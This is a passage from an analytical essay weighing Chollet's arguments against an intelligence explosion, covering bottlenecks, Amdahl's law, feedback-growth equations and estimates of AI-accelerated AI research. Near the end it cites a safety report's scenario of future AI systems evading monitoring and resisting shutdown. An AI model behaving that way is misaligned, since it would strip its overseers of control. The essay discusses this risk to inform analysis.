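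Nobody has tried the experiment, and Yudkowsky uses the coin to describe two ways it could turn out. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like the rule that always predicts 73%, and never adapt. Or it might be like a version of Laplace's rule that starts with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. This rule also begins at 73%, because (72 + 1)/(98 + 2) = 0.73, so the two brains would behave the same way on their first day in the octopus. But its estimate changes with each toss. If the coin lands heads 7% of the time, a thousand tosses bring the estimate down to about 13%, and later tosses bring it closer to 7%.

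One participant in the LessWrong thread suspected that real brains are closer to the flexible kind, and mentioned experiments in which gene therapy gave monkeys an extra colour receptor and their brains learned to use it. This is weak evidence, though, because an extra colour receptor is a much smaller change than eight arms.

Yudkowsky's better reply is that it hardly matters whether human motor control is rigid. Even if it is, people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, just as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. They could also train a neural network to move the arms. An AI designing other AIs would be in the same position as the people at the console. If it did need to learn to control a new body, that might take three days. Chollet's argument shows that a mind needs *some* experience of its surroundings, but not that it needs a lot, or that collecting it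 takes years.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread also parodied the conveyor belt argument, saying that by the same logic, nobody could speed up a computer by buying a faster processor unless they also upgraded the keyboard and mouse. Chollet could answer that a faster processor does nothing for someone who is only typing a letter. But it would greatly help someone running a simulation, so whether the "brain" is the limiting part depends on the job.

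Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026), a personal blog post, agrees with Chollet that minds develop together with their senses and surroundings but draws the opposite conclusion, treating this as "a recipe, not a restriction". AI systems already observe and act through the internet, and some now run chemistry experiments in automated laboratories.

### Children without human culture

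Chollet's third argument is that feral children, who grow up in the wild from their earliest years, "don't develop any human intelligence" and can no longer acquire language when they return to civilization. He admitted that the evidence is scarce.

Yudkowsky doesn't dispute the cases of feral children, but compares them with eyesight. The part of the brain that handles vision doesn't develop properly in a child who never sees light, but that doesn't mean light contains the instructions for building it. Nearly all our ancestors grew up with light, so evolution could build a visual system that relies on it. If one in ten of them had spent childhood in total darkness, evolution would probably have produced a substitute, such as a retina that sends the brain simple made-up shapes to practise on. Human children have likewise always grown up among other humans. Feral children therefore show that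 human development relies on culture, but not how much of our intelligence culture supplies. Nor do they show that a mind designed by engineers would need culture too, since engineers can build things evolution never did, such as vehicles with wheels.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread thought Chollet had contradicted himself, because the octopus argument implies that much of the mind is built in, while the feral children suggest that much of it isn't. The charge seems too strong, since the visual system, in Yudkowsky's example, has a lot of built-in structure and still needs light to develop.

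A machine can get human culture in bulk, without a childhood. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started from a database of expert games. Large language models start from an enormous amount of human writing. These systems still depend on human culture as completely as any child does.

### AlphaGo Zero

The next program, AlphaGo Zero, also did without human games. It learned by playing against itself, and after three days it played far better than any human. Yudkowsky, writing two months after the announcement, considered this a counterexample to much of Chollet's essay. Human players had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, passing it on through games and teaching. He thought that even the most talented person, reinventing the game alone, could not beat a professional of the lowest rank. In his view, a self-taught system could therefore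 overtake an entire human tradition, at least in Go, and the best human performance was no guide to how well a machine could perform.

Yudkowsky saw no sharp boundary between Go and everything else. He argued that civilization must also have taught itself, since "we didn't learn from aliens". He asked why, if a program can surpass human knowledge of Go, a later one couldn't surpass human knowledge of reasoning or of how to do science.

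When Fridman raised AlphaGo in their 2019 conversation, Chollet conceded that ability at one specific task could probably grow explosively "to some extent". In his paper of the same year, he wrote that, as far as he knew, AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero had not been used outside board games. By his definition, self-play is also a way of gaining skill through practice, so AlphaGo Zero could be superb at Go without being very intelligent. That is a fair use of his terms, but it doesn't save his 2017 argument, which was about how far a machine could get ahead of us.

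The counterexample has limits. El Financiero's *¿Será realmente la Inteligencia Artificial General (AGI) la "última invención"?* describes work from 2023 in which researchers steered leading Go programs into unusual positions, where an amateur could reliably beat them. The programs had weaknesses that nobody had noticed in ordinary play.

More importantly, AlphaGo Zero had an environment: a board, fixed rules, an opponent exactly as good as itself, and a clear result at the end of every game. It therefore fits the claim that intelligence needs an environment to work on, but it also shows that the environment can be simulated on a computer and run much faster than human life. Whether Yudkowsky can generalize from Go depends on how many other subjects can be simulated this way.

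The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), an opinion piece that sides with Chollet, draws a useful distinction between subjects. AI has made most progress in those with plenty of data, quick feedback and clear right answers, such as coding and mathematics, and less in those where results are slow and messy, such as curing cancer. The same article reports OpenAI's announcement that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the motion of fluids, in 88 hours. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, such models learn from human text. But mathematics is a far larger subject than Go, and the defence that machines overtake us only at games, which was reasonable in 2019, no longer works.

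### People with very high IQs

Chollet's last argument is about people with IQs far outside the normal range. If the brain were the deciding factor, he wrote, these people would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and "would take over the world", but they don't. He inferred that an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does now.

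Aaronson answered with three names: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" Chollet can reply that these are rare cases in which a great mind met a great problem, and that we never hear about the great minds that didn't. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist who responded to the essay on his blog in December 2017, agreed with Chollet on this point. Barak said that influential people typically did not gain their influence through intelligence alone, and pointed to William James Sidis, an American child prodigy who ended up in obscurity.

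Yudkowsky's main objection is that people are too similar to tell us much about other possible minds. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, and genetics suggests that it can't have contained much new machinery either. If a mental ability needed ten separate genes and half the population carried each one, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination strongly. Complex abilities can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone has nearly all the parts. The differences between people must then be fairly minor, and Yudkowsky compares them to slight differences in trim between cars of the same model.

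He suggests looking at chimpanzees instead. They share about 95% of our genetic material and live on the same planet, but even the cleverest of them has never built a rocket. By Chollet's reasoning, a chimpanzee could have looked at the smartest members of its species and concluded that no animal would ever walk on the Moon.

Chollet's answer is that culture accounts for most of the gap. He wrote that a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". He also described a gifted person of 10,000 years ago, who would have known a single language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read, and met few intellectual challenges. The difference between that person and a modern scientist is surely due mostly to surroundings. But chimpanzees have had just as long to build a civilization, in the same world, and haven't. Something about human brains let us create the culture that now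 accounts for so much of what we can do.

Barak also argued that scientific discovery would speed up, even without superhuman intelligence, if we could simulate a population of average humans in greater numbers and at a higher speed. He thought that people who warn about AI risk focus too much on notions such as intelligence and consciousness. He worried about any technology, intelligent or not, that could do enormous damage and whose behaviour we can't predict, and on that question he counted himself "with the alarmists". A reader can therefore accept Chollet's view of genius and be no less afraid of AI.

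### Knowledge and tools outside the mind

The idea behind Chollet's individual arguments is stronger than the arguments themselves. In his conversation with Fridman, he pointed out that we put our thinking into notes, computer programs, books and other people, so it is hard to say where an intelligent agent ends. A single person can solve only fairly narrow problems, and we handle larger ones through institutions such as science, which he described as a superhuman problem-solving system that runs on a network of brains and extensive infrastructure. On this view, even a very good mind can do very little without stored knowledge, instruments and tools.

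The history of the atomic bomb supports him. The Korea Times cites a calculation by the historian Alex Wellerstein that the laboratory at Los Alamos, where Robert Oppenheimer, Niels Bohr and Richard Feynman worked, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that without scientists there would have been no bomb, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

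This seems right, and anyone who imagines a superintelligence achieving everything by thought alone should take it seriously. But an AI would start in a world already full of libraries, laboratories and factories, and it might get more out of them than we do. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, the blogger Alex Towell observes that a notebook can store 500 variables for us but can't help us consider them all at once, since people can hold only about seven items in mind. He contrasts this with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which handles thousands of interacting parts together. AlphaFold depended on human civilization for its data, since it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, but it then did something people had not managed without it.

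In a passage that Mind Matters quotes, Chollet goes further and argues that a single human brain can't design an intelligence greater than itself, because none of the billions of human brains has done so. He concludes that only civilization as a whole could. A commenter in the LessWrong thread replied that the same reasoning would prove that nobody will ever solve any problem that is still unsolved.

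Yudkowsky looks for the general principle Chollet would need, roughly that no single agent can get much further on a problem than all of civilization has. Deep Blue was already an exception in chess. He also mentions a game that Garry Kasparov won alone against thousands of people, who discussed their moves on an online forum with four chess masters to guide them. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that human brains combine inefficiently because speech connects them so slowly. The evidence is modest, since it was only one game and Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players, but it counts against the assumption that a large group must always outperform one excellent mind.

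### Do the 2017 and 2019 texts agree?

The apparent contradiction between the two texts is mostly one of wording. The general intelligence Chollet denied in 2017 was the universal kind, which he also rejects in the 2019 paper. He did not deny in either text that some minds are much more flexible than others.

Some philosophers now hold a similar view for their own reasons. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the idea that we can rank all intelligent beings on a single scale. It adds that failing at seemingly obvious tasks doesn't by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. That second point counts against the octopus argument, because a human brain that couldn't control eight arms might still be extremely capable at other things.

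The two texts are consistent only if "specialized" no longer means "limited to about our level". In 2019 Chollet wrote that there is "no *a priori* reason" to treat human efficiency as an upper bound. He allowed that people might build systems that generalize better than we do or over a broader range of tasks, and said such systems "would feature intelligence beyond that of humans".

Chollet's 2017 and 2019 accounts still differ over where intelligence is located. In 2017, he attributed it to a whole system of brain, body, surroundings and culture. His 2019 formula scores only the learner, so two learners can go through the same training and get different scores. In the Fridman conversation, he said that a person without a suitable problem has merely "potential intelligence", meaning the performance of the brain, which is close to what the formula measures. If learners can differ in this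 way when everything around them is the same, engineers have something to improve in the learner itself.

### A ceiling close to the human level

Chollet has since offered a new reason to expect a limit. In online remarks from March 2026, quoted in economics writer Noah Smith's Noahpinion post *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, he described intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further improvement makes little difference. He said that smart people aren't quite at the bound. Machines will also have more speed and better memory, he said, but people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

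Some bound of this kind must exist, because no learner can extract information that its data doesn't contain. Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, includes such a bound when he defines superintelligence as flawless abstraction, and flawless prediction wherever prediction is possible (Nautilus, *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, 2026). By this definition, humans are not superintelligent.

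How far human experts fall short of the best possible performance probably varies by subject. Smith quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think chance plays such a large part in many real-world matters that trained people are already near the limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform teams of trained forecasters on events such as elections. They may well be right about elections, but human experts turned out to be far from the limit in Go and in predicting protein structures.

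Towell points out that the no-free-lunch theorem, Chollet's own starting point in 2017, counts against the new claim. Under the theorem, a method can be optimal only for a particular range of problems. If human intelligence is specialized in being human, it may be close to perfect for the problems our ancestors faced, but there is no reason to expect it to be as good at designing drugs or computer chips. Smith notes that even if machines never think much better than the best humans, their owners can run more of them by building more data centres, which nobody can do with people.

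Premise B1 is therefore true in the sense that every mind we know of, including AlphaGo Zero, has needed an environment to learn from and act on. But this does not show that our current environment would limit a machine to roughly human ability. To show that, Chollet needs evidence about how quickly particular obstacles slow a machine down, which has to come from premise B2.

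## Do bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?

The second half of Chollet's 2017 essay is about speed. If only civilization as a whole can create superhuman AI, as Chollet believes, each new AI system will simply join the many tools civilization already uses to improve itself. In a passage that MIRI reproduces, he writes that this process has been going on for a long time and that better brains won't fundamentally change it.

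Chollet points out that self-improving systems are common. Better manufacturing robots can make even better ones, a growing empire gains the means to conquer more land, and an investor who makes money has more to invest. He argues that bottlenecks keep all of them from growing explosively. In the conversation with Fridman excerpted by AI Podcast Clips, he imagines a device whose engine pushes harder the more it accelerates. Air resistance would soon limit its speed, and without air it would reach another limit, such as the speed of light.

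Yudkowsky replies that this definition of self-improvement covers any process with a positive feedback loop. The chain reaction in a nuclear bomb is such a loop, and it runs much faster than human thought, so the slowness of most loops is little evidence about this one. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" almost as broadly, including cases where humans still do nearly all the work or the gains quickly fizzle out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could end civilization, adds that a feedback loop doesn't by itself imply runaway growth. Better AI might not speed up the parts of research that limit progress, and more research might not produce better AI. AI now helps to build AI, but that doesn't settle the matter for either side, because the answer depends on how strong the loop is and what slows it down.

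### Linear progress from growing effort

Chollet's main evidence, as in his 2012 essay, is the history of science, which he considers possibly the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. Science gave us computers and the internet, which speed up science. Yet he says physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000, and mathematics isn't moving significantly faster than in 1920. The numbers of papers and patents have grown exponentially, but he regards these as measures of effort, not results.

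To measure scientific results, Chollet cites the researcher Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries from the past century or so. If scientific output were growing exponentially, either the number of discoveries or their significance should have increased over time. Chollet says the trend is flat in physics, biology and medicine, and he attributes this to discoveries getting harder. Later researchers also need longer training and more expensive equipment, and they spend more time keeping up with each other.

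Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames human institutions. He also notes that every newborn has to learn everything from the beginning, whereas software can copy what it has learned. This is a good answer to the burdens of training and communication, which arise because scientists are people. It doesn't address the harder problems and more expensive experiments that an AI would face too.

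A remark Chollet made to Fridman weakens his evidence more than Yudkowsky's reply does. He suggested that spending on science adjusts to keep progress linear, because researchers expect linear progress. When people invest less, easy discoveries become available, and someone makes them. If he is right, a century of linear progress mostly reflects how much effort society chose to put in, and we can't infer from it how fast science would move if that effort rose a thousandfold in a few years. Chollet calls his view of self-improving AI an intuition and says he isn't trying to prove anything.

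### World GDP and the supernova

In the essay, Chollet argues not only that science is linear but that no complex real-world system keeps growing by a constant factor. He writes that self-improving systems tend to follow a straight line or an S-curve, which rises and then levels off. Yudkowsky answers that world GDP, the total value of what the world economy produces, has grown exponentially. The economy has always had bottlenecks, but people work hard to get around them, which is why a lack of wheat did not end growth in the Middle Ages.

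World GDP is a counterexample to the general claim, but it also shows that growth can be exponential without being explosive. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, which gives people time to adapt. Chollet could therefore drop the word "linear" and still maintain that self-improvement is gradual.

Yudkowsky's other reply, which matters more for safety, is that "bounded, therefore harmless" is a fallacy. He agrees that the speed of light and the supply of atoms limit what any mind can do. But a supernova's heat is also finite, and a fireproof suit won't protect anyone from it. To take comfort from a bottleneck, we need to know how much progress a system can make before reaching it.

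### Researchers a thousand times faster

Chollet wrote that our brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky finds this startling and responds with a thought experiment in which a simulation runs AI researchers' minds 1,000 times faster. The researchers have computers but can't do new experiments in physics or biology, and they would have to choose smaller computing experiments to avoid long waits for results. Yudkowsky guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of only 50, which would still be a huge change.

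Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows what this guess assumes. If a share *p* of a job becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

The denominator is the time the job now takes, if the original time is 1. The unchanged part still takes 1 − p, and the faster part takes p/k.

| Share of the work that speeds up | Speed-up if that share runs 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast |
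|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 98% | 8.5 | 48 | 50 |

Yudkowsky's guess of 50 requires thinking to make up about 98% of the work. If researchers spend half their time waiting for computers, laboratories and deliveries, thinking 1,000 times faster only doubles the pace. For Chollet's remark to be literally true, thinking would have to be a very small share of the work.

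Yudkowsky also guesses that computers 1,000 times faster would speed up current research by at most a factor of 5. If the real figure were close to 5, about 80% of the work would be waiting for computers, and faster brains could speed research up by at most a factor of 1.25. That contradicts his guess of 50, unless researchers change how they work when one resource becomes plentiful. Yudkowsky's sped-up researchers do this by choosing smaller experiments. Amdahl's law doesn't account for such changes, so it can underestimate the benefit of faster thinking. Much of the disagreement about bottlenecks is therefore about how far careful thought can replace experiments.

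### When progress feeds on itself

Amdahl's law describes a single jump in speed. In an intelligence explosion, each improvement also has to help produce the next. The simplest equation for this is

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c\,I^{\,b}$$

*I* is a machine's ability, and the left-hand side is how fast it improves. The constant *c* sets the basic pace, and *b* sets how strongly present ability contributes to further improvement. The table shows four machines that start with an ability of 1 and initially improve by 0.1 per year.

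| b | Ability after t years | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 0.1t | 1.5 | 1.9 | 6 |
| 1/2 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 1.6 | 2.1 | 12 |
| 1 | e^(0.1t) | 1.6 | 2.5 | 148 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 2.0 | 10 | infinite in year 10 |

At b = 0, ability doesn't speed up growth, so growth is linear, as Chollet says it is in science. At b = 1, growth is exponential. If b is above 1, ability under the equation becomes infinite in a finite time. No real machine could do that, but its growth might follow the equation long enough for it to far surpass us.

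After five years, the runaway machine is only a third ahead of the linear one, so a few years of steady progress are not very reassuring. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model that compares the strength of feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. In that model, progress can start to amplify itself before anyone sees it accelerate. Progress can also be rapid without amplifying itself.

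A blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, gives a reason to expect a low value of *b*. In chess, extra computing power brings diminishing returns. If designing machines is similar, so that the rate of improvement grows only with the *logarithm* of intelligence, then intelligence grows barely faster than in a straight line. The post's author, who has studied computational complexity theory, finds this very plausible but says we can't know for sure. The possibility is enough to cast doubt on Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

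The answer can also depend on the scale we use. If a test score is the logarithm of some underlying ability, a score that rises in a straight line means the ability is growing exponentially. Chollet looks at the significance of discoveries and Yudkowsky at the value of goods and services, so "linear" and "exponential" could both accurately describe the same century. A true runaway would show up on either scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite at a certain date, so does its logarithm.

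### The returns to research

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to determine whether AI research has crossed the threshold of 1. They focus on algorithmic efficiency, which rises when better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. They describe feedback using elasticities, which give the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%.

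If the number of researchers stays fixed, *b* is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to the efficiency already achieved. If *b* is below 1, the growth rate falls over time, which the economists call "fizzling out". If it is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They report that Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated an elasticity well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady growth needs more and more researchers. Estimates for software and AI algorithms, by Erdil and colleagues (2024) and by Eth and Davidson (2025), are also below 1 if we leave out AI's own contribution to research.

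So far this supports Chollet. But AI adds a second loop, because more efficient methods produce more capable models, which can do more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues show that the two loops add up:

$$b = \varepsilon_{\text{ideas}} + \varepsilon_{\text{research}} \times \varepsilon_{\text{capability}}$$

The first term is the old effect of existing ideas on new ones. In the second, ε_capability measures how much more capable AI becomes when efficiency rises by 1%, and ε_research measures how much faster improvements arrive when AI becomes 1% more capable. Suppose, for example, that the first term is 0.4, ε_capability is 2 and ε_research is 0.2. Then *b* is 0.8, and progress fizzles out. If AI becomes twice as useful in research, so that ε_research is 0.4, *b* rises to 1.2 and progress accelerates by itself. Chollet's history of science is mostly evidence about the first term,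 since people did the research it describes.

### Has AI research crossed the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which implies that 1% more effort produces 1% more efficiency. They conclude that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point.

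Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding tool. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's own engineers said that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A gain of about 9% per point compounds to fourfold over 16 points. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organization that measures AI systems' abilities, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

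The 9% gain per point is an average over the whole period, so the recent gain could be above the 15% threshold. If AI gave engineers no help over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight, the recent gain would be 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, and they say their model doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

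The threshold is uncertain too. The tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only the first stage of training. A 2026 estimate by Anson Ho, which covers the whole process, is tenfold a year. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. Other evidence points to a higher threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster and efficiency isn't, each unit of effort achieves less. The estimate therefore suggests that nobody has yet shown a self-sustaining acceleration, but it doesn't establish that we are a safe distance from one.

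Anthropic has published other figures that suggest a stronger loop. Favaro and Clark, writing for the company in 2026, reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. They also reported that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the 2025 models. These figures come from the company that sells Claude, and lines of code are a poor measure of discovery. The fourfold gain that engineers reported is only half the growth in their code, and research may have sped up even less. On AI research benchmarks, recent models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but they do badly at complex debugging.

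In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave an 8% chance. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast and the lower ones in the study could both be right because, as Cunningham and colleagues stress, automating all AI research wouldn't guarantee an explosion. Ideas could still become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

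### What could stop the loop

Computing power for experiments is the strongest candidate for a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If thinking can't replace experiments, a large supply of AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers and computing power can replace each other, but their results were inconclusive. Chollet and Yudkowsky would need that measurement to settle their dispute about brains, and nobody has it yet.

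Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to be much better at some parts of research than others, which would cause "growth spurts". Suppose that training a model needs two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. As AI makes that process cheaper, the other accounts for nearly all the remaining cost, so further improvement hardly helps, as in Amdahl's law. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, if a program already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, that efficiency can at most double.

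Better algorithms may not help much without bigger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. In the extreme case, AI researchers could invent much better methods but have to wait for new data centres before using them. But developers may have found methods that suit large models because they were planning to build large models, and might have found different ones if computing power had been scarce.

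Other limits are social. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. However, companies whose models earn more money can buy more chips and data, which eases several bottlenecks at once, as Yudkowsky predicted. But building a data centre takes longer than copying a program, and construction may be the slowest part of the self-improvement loop, which gives Chollet a better argument than the one he made in 2017.

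The loop might also speed up only some kinds of progress. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful across the economy. AI could improve very quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, and slowly at others. Chollet's complaint that AI has skill without intelligence would then remain partly true during an acceleration. But narrow progress can lead to broader progress. A system that is only good at improving algorithms might find one that learns from very few examples, which is the ability Chollet calls intelligence.

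### A loop that belongs to everyone

Chollet expects steady progress because he thinks the real self-improving system is civilization. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* gives a reason to doubt that inference. In its model of several organizations doing AI research, shared improvements can make the group self-amplifying even when no member is self-amplifying alone. So if civilization is the system that improves itself, that rules out the scenario Chollet was attacking, in which a lone machine leaves everyone else behind, but an intelligence explosion could still happen.

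In 2025, eWeek reported, Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI could work like a "GitHub for intelligence". GitHub is a website where programmers share code. In Chollet's version, an AI agent would learn to solve a new task, break the solution into reusable parts, and upload them to a global library, where millions of other agents could use them immediately. Patel said this would basically be the singularity.

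The library would largely remove two of the obstacles that Chollet had used to explain linear progress. Human scientists need years of training to catch up with their field, and they lose more time as the number of colleagues grows. Agents could avoid most of this by downloading each other's skills. They would still face harder problems and slow experiments, so the proposal doesn't contradict the 2017 essay outright. But Chollet told Fridman that science is a very good model of what would happen with a self-improving AI. If everyone instantly knew what anyone had learned, science would be very different from the science whose record he cites.

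The library also shows that a runaway in Chollet's sense of *intelligence* is not the only kind that matters. An agent that downloads a skill hasn't become more efficient at learning. By his 2019 definition, it has gained priors, and its score might even fall. Yet even if intelligence in his sense were limited, the agents together could keep gaining skills, and gain them faster as their number and the library grew.

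### Wang's opposite conclusion

On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that superintelligence was "arriving". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his view that the gaps that still keep models from greatly surpassing people in every field "are no longer intelligence", but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". Chollet made nearly the same point in 2017, writing that our environment limits us more than our brains do. He concluded that better artificial brains would change little, while Wang expects AI to become the main source of progress in almost every field.

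In *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), Wang recalls that in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest problems from a mathematics competition for American high-school students. He considers these problems more demanding than anything most engineers and business people do at work. Models that could solve them still couldn't do ordinary jobs, so he infers that they lacked knowledge, context and practical skill rather than intelligence. Over the next two years, developers filled many of those gaps, and the models became good at coding, cybersecurity and tasks with many steps. Wang argues that AI research is much easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, so AI should soon be able to automate AI research.

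This last step relies on a proof that mathematicians had not confirmed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced days earlier that he believed he had found one with Claude's help, and Common Dreams described the claim as unverified. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported the problem as solved, but Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* says it remains open. Outlook India also describes a smaller, better-supported result. While attempting the hypothesis, an unreleased version of Claude improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two mathematicians examined the work, and a computer can check the proof. A weaker version of Wang's argument could start from this result, since improving such a bound is already research mathematics.

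Even a confirmed proof of the Riemann hypothesis would leave a gap in the argument, because a task can be intellectually easy and still take years of building. Wang, who grew up in Los Alamos, wrote that many physicists would consider the discovery of the atomic bomb a homework problem next to the Riemann hypothesis. But the Manhattan Project spent far more on its uranium and plutonium plants than on the Los Alamos laboratory. If AI research depends on experiments and computing power the way the bomb depended on those plants, then we can infer little about how fast AI can improve itself from its ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

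Wang and Chollet also mean different things by "intelligence". Wang means the ability to solve very hard problems, which Chollet would call skill. On Chollet's definition, a highly intelligent system would quickly learn the know-how of a new field by itself. If engineers had to spend two years supplying that know-how, the models had too little of what Chollet calls intelligence. So Wang's list of remaining gaps partly supports Chollet's description of current AI. It doesn't support his forecast, because the gaps closed within two years regardless of what we call them.

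Which side is right about pace probably depends on the field. AI research takes place on computers, so its experiments can run as fast as companies can supply chips, while a trial of a new medicine has to wait to see whether patients recover. Companies can also choose to slow the loop down, though that bottleneck lasts only as long as they stick to the choice. In a follow-up post quoted by ETV Bharat, Wang said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on all AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than for recursive self-improvement.

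### Does a catastrophe need an explosion?

Premise B2, that self-improvement meets bottlenecks, is true, and Yudkowsky accepts it. But Chollet has not shown that these bottlenecks hold progress to a roughly steady pace. His historical evidence comes from research by people, and the estimates for research by AI are too uncertain for us to know which side of the threshold we are on.

Whether B3 follows depends on what counts as an explosion. If it means growth to infinity, as in Cunningham and colleagues' definition, physics alone rules it out and the conclusion is of little interest. If it means that machines leave human intelligence far behind in a short time, bottlenecks make it less likely but don't exclude it, because a growth spurt could take machines that far before it stopped. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* likewise allows for a period of self-amplification that ends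 once research becomes too difficult, and the machines would keep the abilities they had gained by then.

The weakest of these steps is B4, the claim that without an explosion there will be no sudden catastrophe. If bottlenecks limited AI to speeding up research fivefold, thirty years of progress would still arrive in six. Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid progress would leave less time to set up safeguards, and that laws and regulators might fall behind. It could also turn a small technical lead into a large difference in power between companies or countries. These problems could all arise without the growth rate rising forever.

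A catastrophe might not require self-improvement. According to Outlook India's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people could lose control of future systems if those systems learn to evade monitoring, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. The report says that current systems can't do these things well enough to cause this. But human engineers could give a later system all three abilities at the ordinary pace of progress, without the system helping to design itself. Slow development would give people more chances to notice the danger, but they would still have to recognize it and be willing to stop.

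## What has Chollet said in public about existential risk?

In June 2024, the physicist Sean Carroll guessed on his podcast that Chollet did not "assign a large probability" to AI taking over the world. Chollet said he did not, and blamed the idea that AGI will end humanity on "several deep misconceptions about intelligence". He had been more cautious in 2019, when Lex Fridman asked him about existential threats. Chollet replied that nobody could yet see what the dangers of AI would be in 50 or 100 years.

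Over the years Chollet has given three reasons for not fearing a takeover: current systems lack intelligence, no intelligence explosion is coming, and intelligence is a tool with no goals of its own. The first two are premises A2 and B3. The third is not among the eight premises, but is the only one that could reassure us about a machine far more intelligent than any person. The table also includes his 2018 warnings about Facebook, which concern a danger he does take seriously.

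| Date | Occasion | What he said | Reason it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Essay on the intelligence explosion | No machine will rapidly improve itself far beyond us | No explosion |
| March 2018 | Twitter thread on Facebook | AI gives one company power over what people believe | None, since this is a warning |
| 2018 | Essay, "What worries me about AI" | Mass manipulation is a "dire threat" with current technology | None, since this is a warning |
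| 2019 | First Fridman interview | The singularity is a "belief system" | No explosion |
| 2019 | Same interview, on existential threats | Nobody can foresee the dangers of the next 50 years | None |
| 2020 | Second Fridman interview | Intelligence probably has a hard limit, but humans are nowhere near it | None |
| June 2024 | Interview with Dwarkesh Patel | Intelligence finds a route to a goal once someone has set it | Intelligence is a tool |
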